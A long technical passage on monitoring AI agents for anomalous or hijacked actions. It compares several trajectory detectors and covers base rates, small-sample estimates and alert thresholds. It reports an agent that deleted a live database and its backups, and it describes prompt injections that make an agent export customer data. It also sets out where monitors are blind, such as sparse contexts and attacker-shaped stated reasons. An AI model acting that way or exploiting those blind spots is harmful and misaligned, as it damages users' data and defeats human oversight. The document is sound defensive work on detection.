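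In 11 of the 12 attacks that DriftNet missed, the hijacked action stayed within the user's own systems, such as freezing a card or moving an email, so there was no external address to notice. But in 9 of the 12, the supposed injection contained no readable instruction, which suggests a mistake in the data. Some false alarms came from agents that visited outside websites for good reasons, since a list of contacts is little help in identifying legitimate websites.

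### Different inputs, different blind spots

The last column of this table is partly inferred from each detector's inputs and training, and not every entry has been tested.

| Detector | Input | Deviations it can detect | Deviations it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call windows (Forrest and colleagues) | Order of calls | Unfamiliar combinations of nearby calls | Wrong arguments, and combinations too far apart for the window |
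| TraceAegis | Order, inputs and outputs of tool calls | Skipped or reordered stages, and content that breaks a learned rule | Normal units in abnormal numbers, and workflows that are no longer valid |
| Trajectory Guard | Task and steps | Steps that suit another task or make no sense together | The right type of action on the wrong customer's record |
| TrajAD | Instruction, reasoning, actions and results | Errors, loops and needless continuation, with the first faulty step | Competent work for an illegitimate recipient |
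| DriftNet | Reasoning, actions and results, plus the user's contacts | Obeyed injections, with the affected steps | Misuse of internal systems or known recipients |

DriftNet's input doesn't include the user's instruction, so the detector has to infer the task from the steps and the agent's stated reasoning. This could be a problem with Thursday's export. If the supplier is one of the user's contacts, its address counts as internal on both days. If the agent also states in its reasoning that it is continuing the migration, little in the input contradicts that claim.

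Trajectory Guard receives the assignment, so it is better able to detect that an export doesn't fit a question about an invoice. It would have no basis for detecting that a reply to the customer went to an impostor's address. A company could give one detector both the assignment and the contacts, but it would still need to supply the approved scope, which none of these systems receives.

The systems also need testing on longer runs. The recent coding agents discussed earlier averaged between 13 and 54 actions, while TraceAegis's benign runs averaged 4.7 tool calls in the clinic and 9 in procurement, and AgentDrift's runs have 3 to 11 steps. Trajectory Guard's F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of 2 to 5 steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more, because it compresses every run into a vector of the same size.

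### Detours, retries and changes of phase

Good work often departs from the usual sequence, so a detector that treats every departure as an anomaly will flag careful agents. TrajAD, for example, defines a run as inefficient if a shorter one would have achieved the same outcome. By that definition, comparing row counts after a successful migration is an anomaly, because the data would have arrived safely without the comparison. But nobody knew that until the agent checked. A better definition would judge each step by the information the agent had at the time.

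Other detours begin with something the agent reads. Suppose a customer asking about an invoice adds that she has moved house. The agent updates her address and then returns to the invoice. In one of DriftNet's attacks, the agent likewise reads an instruction, follows it for one or two steps, and resumes its task. The customer's request is probably acceptable because she has the right to change her own address. If she had asked for another customer's address, the agent would have been wrong to comply, even though the pattern of steps would be the same.

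Retries are easier to judge if the detector has the result of the previous call. When an agent sends Maria 40 euros twice, the second payment may be a reasonable retry if the first one failed, and a mistake if it succeeded. A detector that receives only the names and arguments of the calls can't distinguish these cases. Timeouts are hard to judge even with the results, because the payment may have gone through without a confirmation. The agent should check the balance before trying again, so a missing check is a better warning sign than the repeated call.

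TrajAD's input includes the results of calls, but many of its anomalies are successful runs with loops inserted. If the original runs contained few failed calls, the model may have learned to treat repetition in general as anomalous.

Long tasks also have *phases*, periods in which different actions are normal. In a migration, the agent reads table definitions, copies the data, compares the two systems and finally deletes the old records. The start of a new phase looks abrupt even when it is routine. Suppose the agent reads 200 table definitions in a row and then makes its first copy. Another read follows 199 of those reads, and a copy follows one. The first copy therefore has a probability of 1 in 200 given the previous action, and scores 7.6 bits, although every migration contains this transition. The window method does better because it checks only whether the pair has occurred before.

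A detector that uses frequencies could estimate which phase the agent is in and average over the possibilities:

$$P(a_t \mid \text{history}) = \sum_h P(h \mid \text{history})\, P(a_t \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the phase. Suppose a copy has a probability of 0.1% during preparation and 90% during copying. If the detector assigns a 5% chance that copying has begun, a copy has a probability of 4.6% and scores 4.4 bits. If its input shows that the agent has just read the last of the 200 definitions, the chance that copying has begun might rise to 90%. A copy then has a probability of 81% and scores 0.3 bits.

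Where possible, a detector should use the results of tool calls to decide whether a run has entered a new phase, because the agent's own statement that it has finished preparing could be mistaken or the work of an attacker. This matters most before deletion. In a migration, deleting the old records is normal at the end but disastrous before the new system has a complete copy. A detector that checked only the order of steps would allow the deletion once the agent had compared the row counts, even if the comparison showed 10,000 missing rows. The detector must therefore confirm that the counts match before it treats the run as being in the last phase.

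## How narrowly to define the comparison group

The agent, the task, the permissions and the phase of the work can each change what is normal. A comparison group can take all four into account by including only past sessions that match on each, but every extra condition leaves fewer sessions to count, and some conditions hide the anomaly as well as excluding irrelevant sessions.

### One session, many groups

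Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the *reference-class problem*. It arises when a case belongs to two groups, neither of which contains the other, and its probability depends on which group is used. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) adapts this definition from Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007).

One illustration of the problem is a rodeo that 1,000 people attended but only 10 paid for. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred, who attended, is both Canadian and a former Boy Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if he is compared with all attendees, 33% if he is compared with Canadians and 10% if he is compared with former Boy Scouts. The narrowest group, Canadian former Boy Scouts, gives no answer because Alfred is its only member.

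These particular numbers settle the question. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make eleven people, but only ten people paid, so someone must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. If 12 people had paid, the question would still be open.

Suppose an agent's Dublin copy exports the customer table while handling its first refund ticket. It made exports in 9 of its 1,000 past sessions, so the export scores 6.8 bits against its own record. Across all agents, 0.01% of refund tickets led to an export, which gives 13.3 bits. A threshold of 10 bits would flag the export only in the comparison across all agents. Both counts are correct, and the log can't be used to choose between them because it contains no earlier refund tickets handled by the Dublin copy.

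Labelled cases could help. Calikus and colleagues point out that without them, nobody can verify whether a chosen context reveals the anomalies. In their method, an expert labels a limited number of cases, selected to favour anomalies that most contexts miss. The method then gives more weight to the contexts that find those anomalies. A company whose agents have rarely misbehaved would have few such anomalies to label.

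Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when a model makes many predictions. Two models can match the observed average of every group checked so far and still often differ by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$ on individual sessions. Those sessions can be split into two sets, one where the first model's estimate is higher and one where it is lower. Within each set, the models' average predictions differ by more than $\epsilon$, so at least one model's average is more than $\epsilon/2$ from the observed rate. Correcting that model on the set reduces its squared error. Repeating this on sets large enough to measure eventually leaves two models that rarely differ by more than $\epsilon$.

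Roth and Tolbert estimate that fewer than 34,000 samples are enough to make two reasonably accurate models agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases. That tolerance would be useful for predicting hospital readmissions but is too coarse for rare actions. Two detectors that put an export's probability at 0.01% and 4% would count as agreeing, though their scores are 13.3 and 4.6 bits. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, the same formula gives about 30 billion samples. This is the worst case, but even a hundredth of that is more sessions than most companies will ever log. Roth and Tolbert also accept that the problem remains for any single prediction, which matters here because each alert is about a single session.

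### Two sessions per cell

Suppose the company expands to 50 agents, 40 types of task, 6 sets of permissions and 4 phases of work. A *cell* is one combination of these, and there are

$$50 \times 40 \times 6 \times 4 = 48{,}000$$

of them. A log of 100,000 sessions contains about two per cell. Even if every session passed through all four phases and counted in four cells, the average would only be about eight. Distinguishing weekdays from weekends would double the number of cells again.

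Agents specialise, so many of these cells will stay empty. If each agent handled only four types of task, with one set of permissions, 800 cells would be in use, with an average of 125 sessions in each. But the sessions won't be spread evenly. Invoice questions may fill a few cells with thousands of sessions, while an agent on an unfamiliar task may fall in a cell with only three. A company would most like a reliable score for the unfamiliar task.

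### What zero occurrences show

Most small cells will contain no exports at all, which doesn't mean that exports never happen there. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent sessions is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a record is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact version for small medical trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the approximation, called the *rule of three*, for samples of more than 30. The paper addresses surgeons who claimed no deaths or complications in their keyhole operations.

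| Sessions in the cell, none with an export | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper bound | Surprisal at the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150% | 78% | 0.4 bits |
| 20 | 15% | 14% | 2.8 bits |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 6.1 bits |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.0 bits |

Two sessions without an export are compatible with an agent that exports the table most of the time. It takes about 3,000 sessions without an export to support the claim that exports happen in under 0.1% of a cell's sessions. A threshold of 10 bits corresponds to roughly the same probability, so a smaller cell's own record is not enough to justify such a score. Filling all 48,000 cells would take 144 million sessions, or about 277 years at 200 sessions a week for each of the 50 agents.

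The sessions also have to be independent. If a scheduled job starts the same request 3,000 times, those sessions provide little more evidence than a single session about how the agent handles other requests.

Splitting a log into smaller groups weakens the claim that a behaviour is rare, even if the log contains no instances of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups such as age and gender. A company with 3,000 sessions and no exports can put the export rate below 0.1%. If it splits those sessions into 30 groups of 100, it can only put the rate for each group below 3%.

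Using the upper bound as the false-positive probability can make a disorder look less likely, so it is not always the cautious choice. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) give an example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023% for the false-positive rate, and at that rate the chance that she had the disorder was about 2%. Using all the available information, the researchers estimated the rate at 1 in 14,000, which put the chance at 5.3%.

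A detector that used the bound would make the same mistake. In a cell with 20 sessions and no exports, it would assign exports a 14% probability and score them at 2.8 bits. An attacker would therefore be safest in the cells where the company had the least data.

### Borrowing from a larger group

A small cell can borrow evidence from a larger group that contains it, which this section calls its *parent*. Statisticians call the method *partial pooling*. It uses the formula that gave new agents a starting estimate from their peers:

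$$\hat{p} = \frac{k + m p}{n + m}$$

Here the cell has $k$ exports in $n$ sessions, $p$ is the parent's export rate, and $m$ is the number of imaginary sessions the parent contributes. Suppose a cell has no exports in 20 sessions, its parent has a rate of 2%, and $m$ is 50. The estimate is $(0 + 1)/(20 + 50)$, or 1.4%, which is between the cell's own rate of zero and the parent's 2%.

Winkler and colleagues provide the theory behind this. They describe prior knowledge about a rate with a *beta distribution* with parameters $a$ and $b$. This is equivalent to having already seen $a$ occurrences in $a + b$ cases, so in the example $a$ is 1 and $a + b$ is 50. After $k$ occurrences in $n$ new cases, the average of the updated distribution is $(a + k)/(a + b + n)$, which is the same formula.

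The Laplace correction is the special case in which $a$ and $b$ are both 1. It assumes, before any data, that the rate is as likely to be above 50% as below it, which is implausible for exports in support sessions. Winkler and colleagues show that other supposedly neutral starting assumptions give very different answers when no events have been observed, so there is no neutral choice.

The value of $m$ also needs care. In Winkler and colleagues' main example, radiologists know that a contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer, causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new contrast agent has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on its risk. Winkler and colleagues instead start from the old agent's risk, give it a weight of only 28 patients, and get an estimate of 0.022% with an upper bound of 0.11%.

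That estimate seems too optimistic. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of no reactions in 167 patients, so this result is weak evidence that it is safer. Yet the estimate fell to a seventh of the old risk, because a weight of 28 patients is too small to keep it near that risk. Similarly, a few weeks without a rare action could make that action look almost impossible to a detector. The next table keeps the cell with no exports in 20 sessions and changes only the weight of the parent.

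| Imaginary sessions, $m$ | Estimated export rate | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4% | 8.0 bits |
| 50 | 1.4% | 6.1 bits |
| 500 | 1.9% | 5.7 bits |

The choice of $m$ should depend on how much the cells under one parent differ from each other. With a parent rate of 2%, a value of 50 suits cells whose true rates have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. If the true rates are closer together, $m$ should be larger because the parent rate predicts each cell's rate better. A company can estimate the spread from cells with plenty of data, though sparse cells may differ more.

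Partial pooling makes up for missing data, but someone still has to choose the parent. Suppose the Dublin copy has now handled 20 refund tickets without an export. With $m$ at 50, using the copy's overall rate of 0.9% as the parent gives the next export a score of 7.3 bits, while using the 0.01% rate for refund tickets gives 13.8 bits. The two scores are still on opposite sides of a 10-bit threshold.

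### Combining local and global estimates

A detector can also avoid choosing a single parent by learning from all past cases how behaviour depends on the context. ROCOD, the method from Liang and Parthasarathy's *Robust Contextual Outlier Detection* (2016), takes a weighted average of a *local* estimate, based on similar cases, and a *global* one, from a regression on all cases:

$$\hat{y} = \lambda\, \hat{y}_{\text{local}} + (1 - \lambda)\, \hat{y}_{\text{global}}, \qquad \lambda = \sqrt{\frac{n}{n_{\max}}}$$

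Here $n$ is the number of cases similar to a given case, and $n_{\max}$ is the largest $n$ in the data. The anomaly score is the distance between the expected and actual behaviour, with more weight on attributes that the method predicts well.

Suppose an invoice session has 100 similar past sessions, and the most that any session has is 10,000. Then $\lambda$ is 0.1. If the agent read an average of 12 records in the similar sessions and the regression predicts 20, the expected number is 19.2. With 2,500 similar sessions it would be 16, and with none it would be 20, the regression's prediction.

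The weight $\lambda$ for one session can fall because a different task becomes more common. If a very common task grows until one of its sessions has 40,000 similar ones, $\lambda$ for the invoice session falls to 0.05, although its own 100 comparisons are as informative as before. Partial pooling with $m$ at 50 would give the cell's own record a weight of 67% whatever happened in other cells.

Liang and Parthasarathy compared the method with Song and colleagues' mixture model, and with versions of their own method that used only one of the two estimates, on six data sets. They planted the anomalies in the first four sets below, while the other two contain real ones. The figures are areas under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

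| Data set | Combined | Local only | Global only | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.913 | 0.781 | 0.679 | 0.628 |
| Body fat | 0.750 | 0.614 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Ocean and weather readings | 0.990 | 0.964 | 0.883 | 0.220 |
| House prices | 0.766 | 0.312 | 0.634 | 0.232 |
| Promotional accounts on Twitter | 0.146 | 0.136 | 0.124 | 0.125 |
| Network intrusions | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.051 | 0.027 |

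The combined method was never worse than the local or global estimate alone, which is good evidence for combining them. But it scored far lower in tests with real anomalies than in tests with planted ones. On the network data, 60 of its 100 top-ranked cases were real intrusions, compared with 7 for the local estimate and 2 for the global one. Most of the 1,094 intrusions were further down the ranking, where precision was poor.

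Plots of the network data suggest that the combined method did better because it avoided flagging groups of normal connections with rare contexts, which Song and colleagues' method had flagged. Liang and Parthasarathy do not count these cases.

For agents, the global estimate is best suited to quantities. If a migration is ten times as large as any before it, a regression can reasonably predict ten times as many rows. The detector should report $\lambda$ with the score, so a reviewer can see when the expectation came entirely from the regression.

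A detector can also retrieve a fixed number of the most similar past cases, however distant they are. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, do this to explain faults in industrial sensor data. To estimate how much one sensor contributes to an alarm, they replace its readings with readings from similar normal periods and measure how far the anomaly score falls. They ignore the suspect sensor when searching for similar periods, so a faulty reading can't help select its own comparison group.

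### Context that explains the fault away

The same error can occur when a company has plenty of data. Suppose Thursday's agent opened a web page that contained an instruction to export the customer table, and the detector's context includes whether the agent has read a request to export something. In the past, agents had read such requests only during the migrations, when they came from an engineer. The detector therefore compares Thursday's export with the migrations and scores it at 0.7 bits instead of 13.3. This can happen even if the log contains no earlier attacks.

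The detector now predicts the agent better, since an agent that reads a convincing instruction may well obey it. But the company wanted to know whether the agent should have exported the table. Anyone who knew the model, its settings and every word of its input could predict almost everything it did, apart from the randomness in how it selects words. Hardly any action would then be surprising, including the harmful ones.

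This mistake is *over-conditioning*. The attacker's text caused the export, so the export looks normal once the detector takes that text as given. Similarly, the row count of Thursday's export looked normal because the detector had taken the command and the destination as given.

Whether a variable causes this problem depends on the fault. In Calikus and colleagues' heating example, a broken valve sends too much hot water through the pipes for the heat consumed, so heat consumption is useful context for judging the flow rate. But if a faulty thermostat heats the building in July, consumption and flow rise together, and the flow rate looks normal for that consumption. To detect this fault, the detector has to compare consumption with the weather, which the thermostat cannot change.

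### Three questions for each variable

Before using a variable as context, a company can ask who can set it, when it was set, and whether the suspected fault could have changed it. The table applies these questions to an agent that may have obeyed a planted instruction.

| Variable | Who can set it | When it takes its value | Could the planted instruction have changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task type in the ticket system | Staff who assign the work | Before the session | No |
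| Version of the model and prompt | The company or the model provider | Before the session | No |
| Text of the customer's message | Anyone who writes to support | Before the session | Yes, the message may contain the instruction |
| The agent's memory | The agent, in earlier sessions | Before the session | Yes, if an earlier session stored the instruction |
| Permissions | Administrators, or the agent if it can request more | Before or during the session | Only permissions granted during the session |
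| Phase of the work | The agent, through its earlier steps | During the session | Yes, unless reliable tool results confirm the phase |
| Text of a web page | Anyone who can edit the page | When the agent opens it | Yes |
| The agent's stated reason | The agent | Just before the action | Yes |

A variable is safe to use as context if the fault could not have changed it. A customer's message and a poisoned memory both exist before the session starts, so timing alone doesn't show that a variable is safe. Knowing who normally sets the variable isn't enough either. Administrators grant permissions, but an agent that has read a planted instruction might ask them for more, so the detector should use the permissions from the start of the session. Conseca and Sapien keep untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy for a similar reason.

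Which variables can safely define the comparison group depends on the suspected fault. If a company is worried that an employee is misusing an agent, it can't rely on the assigned task, because the employee may have written it. A malicious assignment that asks for an export would make the export look normal. The approval record could still be safe to use if somebody else has to sign it. No single set of variables works for every fault, so a company needs several checks that use different sets.

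Leaving out a variable also puts more sessions in each cell. Without the phase of work, the 48,000 cells become 12,000, with about eight sessions each.

### The agent's stated reasons

Many agents write down a reason before they act, and some detectors, including TrajAD and DriftNet, use it. But the agent writes this reason during the session, so an instruction planted in something it has already read could have changed the reason. If the agent states on Thursday that it is finishing the migration, a detector that accepts this would compare the export with exports in migrations and score it at 0.7 bits.

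The reason is still useful as behaviour. Let $c$ be the trusted context, $r$ the stated reason and $a$ the action. The surprisal of the reason and the action together is

$$S(r, a \mid c) = S(r \mid c) + S(a \mid c, r)$$

Suppose agents claim to be doing a migration in one of every 20,000 support sessions. The claim scores 14.3 bits and the export scores 0.7 given the claim, for a total of 15.0. If the agent instead claims to be investigating the invoice, the claim is ordinary, but an export is still very unlikely given that claim. The total is high in both cases, so the agent cannot lower it much by making a different claim.

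Adding the terms this way was a mistake for the assigned task, because the agent isn't responsible for receiving an unusual assignment. It makes sense for the stated reason, because the agent produced it. The detector first has to sort reasons into a few broad purposes, since the exact wording of almost every reason is new and would otherwise get a high score.

### Legitimate explanations

These exclusions also discard good explanations. A customer may ask for a copy of her data halfway through a conversation, or a tool may return an error that explains why the agent tried another route. In the company's log, the Dublin copy made nine of the ten exports in support sessions to answer the data-protection officer. A detector that ignores everything agents read during a session could give all ten the same score of 13.3 bits.

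Often, though, the detector can get the same information from a safer variable. Anyone can post a false request from the data-protection officer for the customer table on a web page, but doing so doesn't log them in as the officer. If the detector uses the authenticated user as context instead of the text of the request, the officer's exports score only 1.7 bits, and an export that merely mentions the officer doesn't get this lower score. Similarly, the company can look up the customer's request in her account, where she had to sign in to make it.

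Some explanations for unusual behaviour can't be checked against an independent record. For example, an agent might read on a supplier's help page that a broken tool requires a full export. The page could be right, and the agent might have no other way to finish its task. If the detector ignores the page, it will raise false alarms in cases like this. But if it accepted the page's explanation, an attacker would only have to publish a similar one to avoid detection.

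The detector can calculate the score with and without the explanation. If the export scores 13.3 bits without the help page and 0.7 with it, the reviewer knows that the export looks normal only because of that page and can ask the supplier whether the advice is real. Until someone confirms it, the company should act on the higher score for exports and other actions that are hard to undo. For a harmless detour, such as reading a second help page, it can accept the explanation and save the reviewer's time.

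## Turning scores into alerts

Once every session has a score, a company has to decide which scores are high enough for a person to investigate. Bad sessions are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the company's agents now run 18,000 sessions a day, and the agent does something it shouldn't in 1 of every 10,000 (the *base rate*). A detector catches 90% of the bad sessions and has a *false-positive rate* of 0.2%, meaning it also flags 0.2% of the normal ones. On an average day there are 1.8 bad sessions, and the detector flags 1.6 of them along with 36 normal sessions. Its *precision*, the share of alerts that are correct, is only about 4%.

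With base rate $b$, detection rate $d$ and false-positive rate $f$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this formula to detecting computer break-ins. It first gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the people who are ill. Most people guess a much higher figure because they ignore the base rate.

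Axelsson then imagined a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. If the detector catches both but also raises 100 false alarms a day, its precision is about 2%. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, its precision would be 66% if it caught every break-in and 58% if it caught only 70% of them. Reducing false alarms therefore raises precision more than catching the last few intruders does. For the company's agents, catching every bad session would raise precision from 4.3% to 4.8%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 8.3%.

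When Axelsson compared published results with his requirement, every anomaly detector had a false-positive rate at least ten times too high. Those detectors date from the 1990s, but newer ones built for agents have the same problem. TraceAegis raised about 10 false alarms in 300 benign clinic runs, which would be 600 a day at this company. DriftNet flagged 1.5% of runs with nothing suspicious in them, which would be about 270 a day. Both had much higher precision in their own tests because 19% of TraceAegis's test runs and 45% of DriftNet's were bad. If half of the company's sessions were bad, the detector with 4% precision would have 99.8% precision.

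Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The company's detector classifies 99.8% of sessions correctly, but a detector that never raised an alert would be right 99.99% of the time.

Low precision may also make people stop trusting the alerts. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested to him that most would lose faith in a system if half of its alarms were false. At this company, if bad sessions occur independently, every alert would be false on about one day in five. In Snowflake's review, 21 of the 610 flagged sessions were confirmed cases, a precision of 3.4%.

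*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alert is expensive but ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. The paper proposes policies based on waiting times. Waiting may give a company time to collect more evidence, but it does little to stop an agent that can copy the customer table with one call.

The company also has to choose whether to measure false positives per call or per session. If each session contains 20 tool calls and the detector has a false-positive rate of 0.2% per call, it will raise 720 false alerts a day instead of 36. Grouping the alerts by session barely helps if they occur independently, because about 700 sessions would still contain at least one. A false-positive rate is hard to interpret unless the vendor states whether it applies to calls or sessions.

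The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and few companies could measure their own. Precision would be 31% if 1 session in 1,000 were bad, and 0.4% if 1 in 100,000 were. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 random sessions and find no bad ones to establish that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

### Adding a contextual second check

A second check can use context to dismiss false alerts before they reach a person. For example, the data-protection officer may have requested an export, or a scan may have been part of an approved security test. If the check removes nine in ten false alerts and no true ones, 3.6 false alerts a day remain, and precision rises to about 31%.

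In practice, the check will probably dismiss some true cases too.

| Second check | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Bad sessions missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.62 | 36 | 4.3% | 66 |
| Dismisses 90% of false alerts and no true ones | 1.62 | 3.6 | 31% | 66 |
| Dismisses 90% of false alerts and 20% of true ones | 1.30 | 3.6 | 26% | 184 |
| Dismisses 90% of false alerts and 50% of true ones | 0.81 | 3.6 | 18% | 361 |
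| Dismisses 90% of both | 0.16 | 3.6 | 4.3% | 598 |

In the fourth row, the check more than quadruples precision, but the company now misses over half of its bad sessions. Reviewers would probably welcome the change, since they would notice the drop in false alerts but not the true alerts they no longer receive. In the last row, the check is no better than discarding nine alerts in ten at random.

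When a contextual check dismisses a true case, the context is probably faulty, such as an expired approval or a wrong task label.

The company has to measure the second check on sessions that the first detector flagged. A check that correctly clears 90% of ordinary sessions may clear a much smaller share of the flagged ones, because those are unusual. If the check relies on the same evidence as the detector, such as the number of rows exported, it will tend to repeat the detector's mistakes. A check that uses the approval record is more useful because it adds evidence the detector didn't use.

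### One threshold or several

The simplest rule is one global threshold, such as flagging any session that contains an action with a surprisal above 10 bits. This is easy to explain, but it flags too many sessions in tasks where normal behaviour varies widely. If a web research agent opens one of 5,000 equally likely websites in each session, every website scores 12.3 bits and the rule flags every session. Raising the threshold to 13 bits would stop these alerts, but it would also miss an action that occurs in only 1 in 5,000 support sessions. Conditioning the score on the task doesn't prevent this problem, because some tasks involve more rare actions than others.

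A threshold for each context solves this problem. The company could flag the highest-scoring 0.2% of sessions in each type of work, so that it compares research sessions only with other research sessions. Such a threshold is hard to set for small contexts, because a group of 500 past sessions contains on average only one session above it. A fixed percentage can also hide a widespread problem. If an attack affects half of the day's support sessions and the company recalculates the threshold daily, the rule will still flag only 0.2% of that day's support sessions.

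Contexts can differ in risk even when the detector flags the same share of sessions in each. In the next table, the detector still catches 90% of the bad sessions in each context, but the base rates differ.

| Context | Sessions a day | Base rate | Alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 12,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 24 | 0.27 | 1.1% |
| Web research | 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.45 | 4.5% |
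| Database maintenance | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.90 | 45% |

An alert about database maintenance is 40 times as likely to be correct as one about customer support. Unflagged sessions differ by the same factor, with about 1 in 10,000 maintenance sessions being bad, compared with 1 in 400,000 support sessions. If reviewers have time for only 36 alerts a day, the best way to divide them between contexts is to make the least suspicious flagged session in each equally worth reviewing. The contexts could then have very different alert rates.

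How much a session is worth reviewing also depends on the damage it could do. Let $p$ be the probability that the session is bad, $L$ the loss that a review would prevent, and $r$ the cost of the review. A review is worthwhile if

$$p\,L > r$$

If a review costs 20 euros and opening the wrong customer's invoice causes 100 euros of harm, a review is worthwhile only if the action is more than 20% likely to be bad. If wrongly deleting a live database would cost 500,000 euros, a review is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 25,000. Surprisal can't replace $p$, the probability that an action is bad, because a rare action isn't necessarily wrong.

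A severe action can therefore deserve review even when it is common. Suppose agents delete a live database in 20 of the 1,000 maintenance sessions each day, usually because a newer copy has replaced it. Each deletion scores only 5.6 bits, so a threshold of 10 bits would never flag one. If one deletion in 5,000 is a mistake that loses 500,000 euros, the average loss is 100 euros per deletion, while a review costs 20 euros. Reviewing all 20 deletions would cost 400 euros a day and could prevent one such loss about every 250 days. This would be worthwhile if reviewers caught more than one mistake in five.

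This only works if the review happens before the deletion. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, an agent at the software company PocketOS encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task in May and responded by deleting a live database and its backups. The chief executive claimed the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. Even a high anomaly score could not have saved the data if the alert came after the deletion.

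Many companies already consider possible harm when deciding whether an agent may act alone. In a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, described in The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but required human review for riskier actions. When an agent exceeded its scope, 38% required human approval, 24% required only a log entry and 11% blocked the action automatically. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, conducted the survey, which the company Token Security commissioned.

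Estimates of harm are usually guesses, and a guess that is ten times too high lowers the threshold by a factor of ten. Harm also accumulates, so the company should estimate it for the whole session as well as for each call. If the agent looks up 4,000 customers in one session, each lookup may be too minor to review even if the total harm is large enough to justify a review.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

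Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview in September 2026, divides the work between cheap and expensive checks. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

1. Fast statistical and machine-learning models look for outliers and reduce the number of sessions that need further analysis.
2. A language model analyses the flagged sessions, gives a verdict and explains it in plain language.
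3. A closer analysis examines individual tool calls, including their results and the history of their arguments.

Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes an inventory agent with a tool called `list_inventory`. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the tool with a different *offset*, the position in the catalogue where each batch begins, until it has retrieved everything. No call fails or explicitly breaks a policy. The first layer flags the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive. The second analyses the whole exchange and classifies the pattern as systematic scraping. If the case needs more scrutiny, the third examines the individual calls and how the offsets changed.

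The system labels the session "resource exhaustion", with critical severity and 95% probability. It recommends limiting or blocking the user's access to the tool, adding authorisation checks for bulk access, and creating an alert for requests with large offsets.

This is a collective anomaly, but whether it is misconduct depends on context. A user preparing the annual stock count might need the whole catalogue and ask for it in the same way. Google requires customers to record the agent's prompts and responses, so the second layer could identify a stock count if the user mentioned it. But a user trying to steal the catalogue could mention a stock count too, and an approval stored elsewhere might not appear in the recorded prompts and responses.

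The 95% figure is also hard to interpret because Google Cloud's overview gives no figures for how often such findings are correct. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a probability of 95% requires evidence that is about 190,000 times as likely in a bad session as in a normal one. The company's detector flags 90% of bad sessions and 0.2% of normal ones, so an alert is only 450 times as likely in a bad session. The later layers would have to supply the remaining factor of about 420. Thousands of orderly requests might be strong enough evidence of scraping, but they would be much weaker evidence that the scraping was unauthorised.

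### Sessions that the first pass drops

The language model analyses only the sessions that the first layer flagged, so a mistake by the first layer is final. If $d_1$ is the share of bad sessions that the first pass flags, and $d_2$ is the share of those that the later stages confirm, the whole system detects

$$d = d_1 \times d_2$$

With $d_1$ at 60%, the system can never detect more than 60%, even with a perfect model in the second layer.

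This is a particular problem for contextual anomalies. A first pass can easily detect catalogue scraping because it involves so many calls, but Thursday's export needs only one. If the first pass didn't account for the task, it would give the export only 6.4 bits and drop the session at a threshold of 10. The second layer would then never receive the session, even though it might have immediately identified the export as unrelated to an invoice.

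Suppose 40% of bad sessions are abnormal only for their task. A first pass that ignores the task flags 5% of these and 95% of the other bad sessions, so 59% of all bad sessions reach the second layer. Adding the task type to the first pass takes almost no extra work and would help with cases like the export, but not with cases where the agent opens the wrong customer's record.

The company could also make the first pass less strict. If it flagged 5% of normal sessions instead of 0.2%, the model would have to read about 900 a day. To keep false alerts at 3.6 a day, the model would have to dismiss 99.6% of those. Severe actions could skip the first pass and go straight to the model, however ordinary they looked.

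Sampling the dropped sessions at random is useful for finding common faults but not rare ones. If the first pass catches 90% of bad sessions, about 1 in 100,000 of the dropped ones is bad. A reviewer who checked 100 dropped sessions a day would find a bad one roughly every three years.

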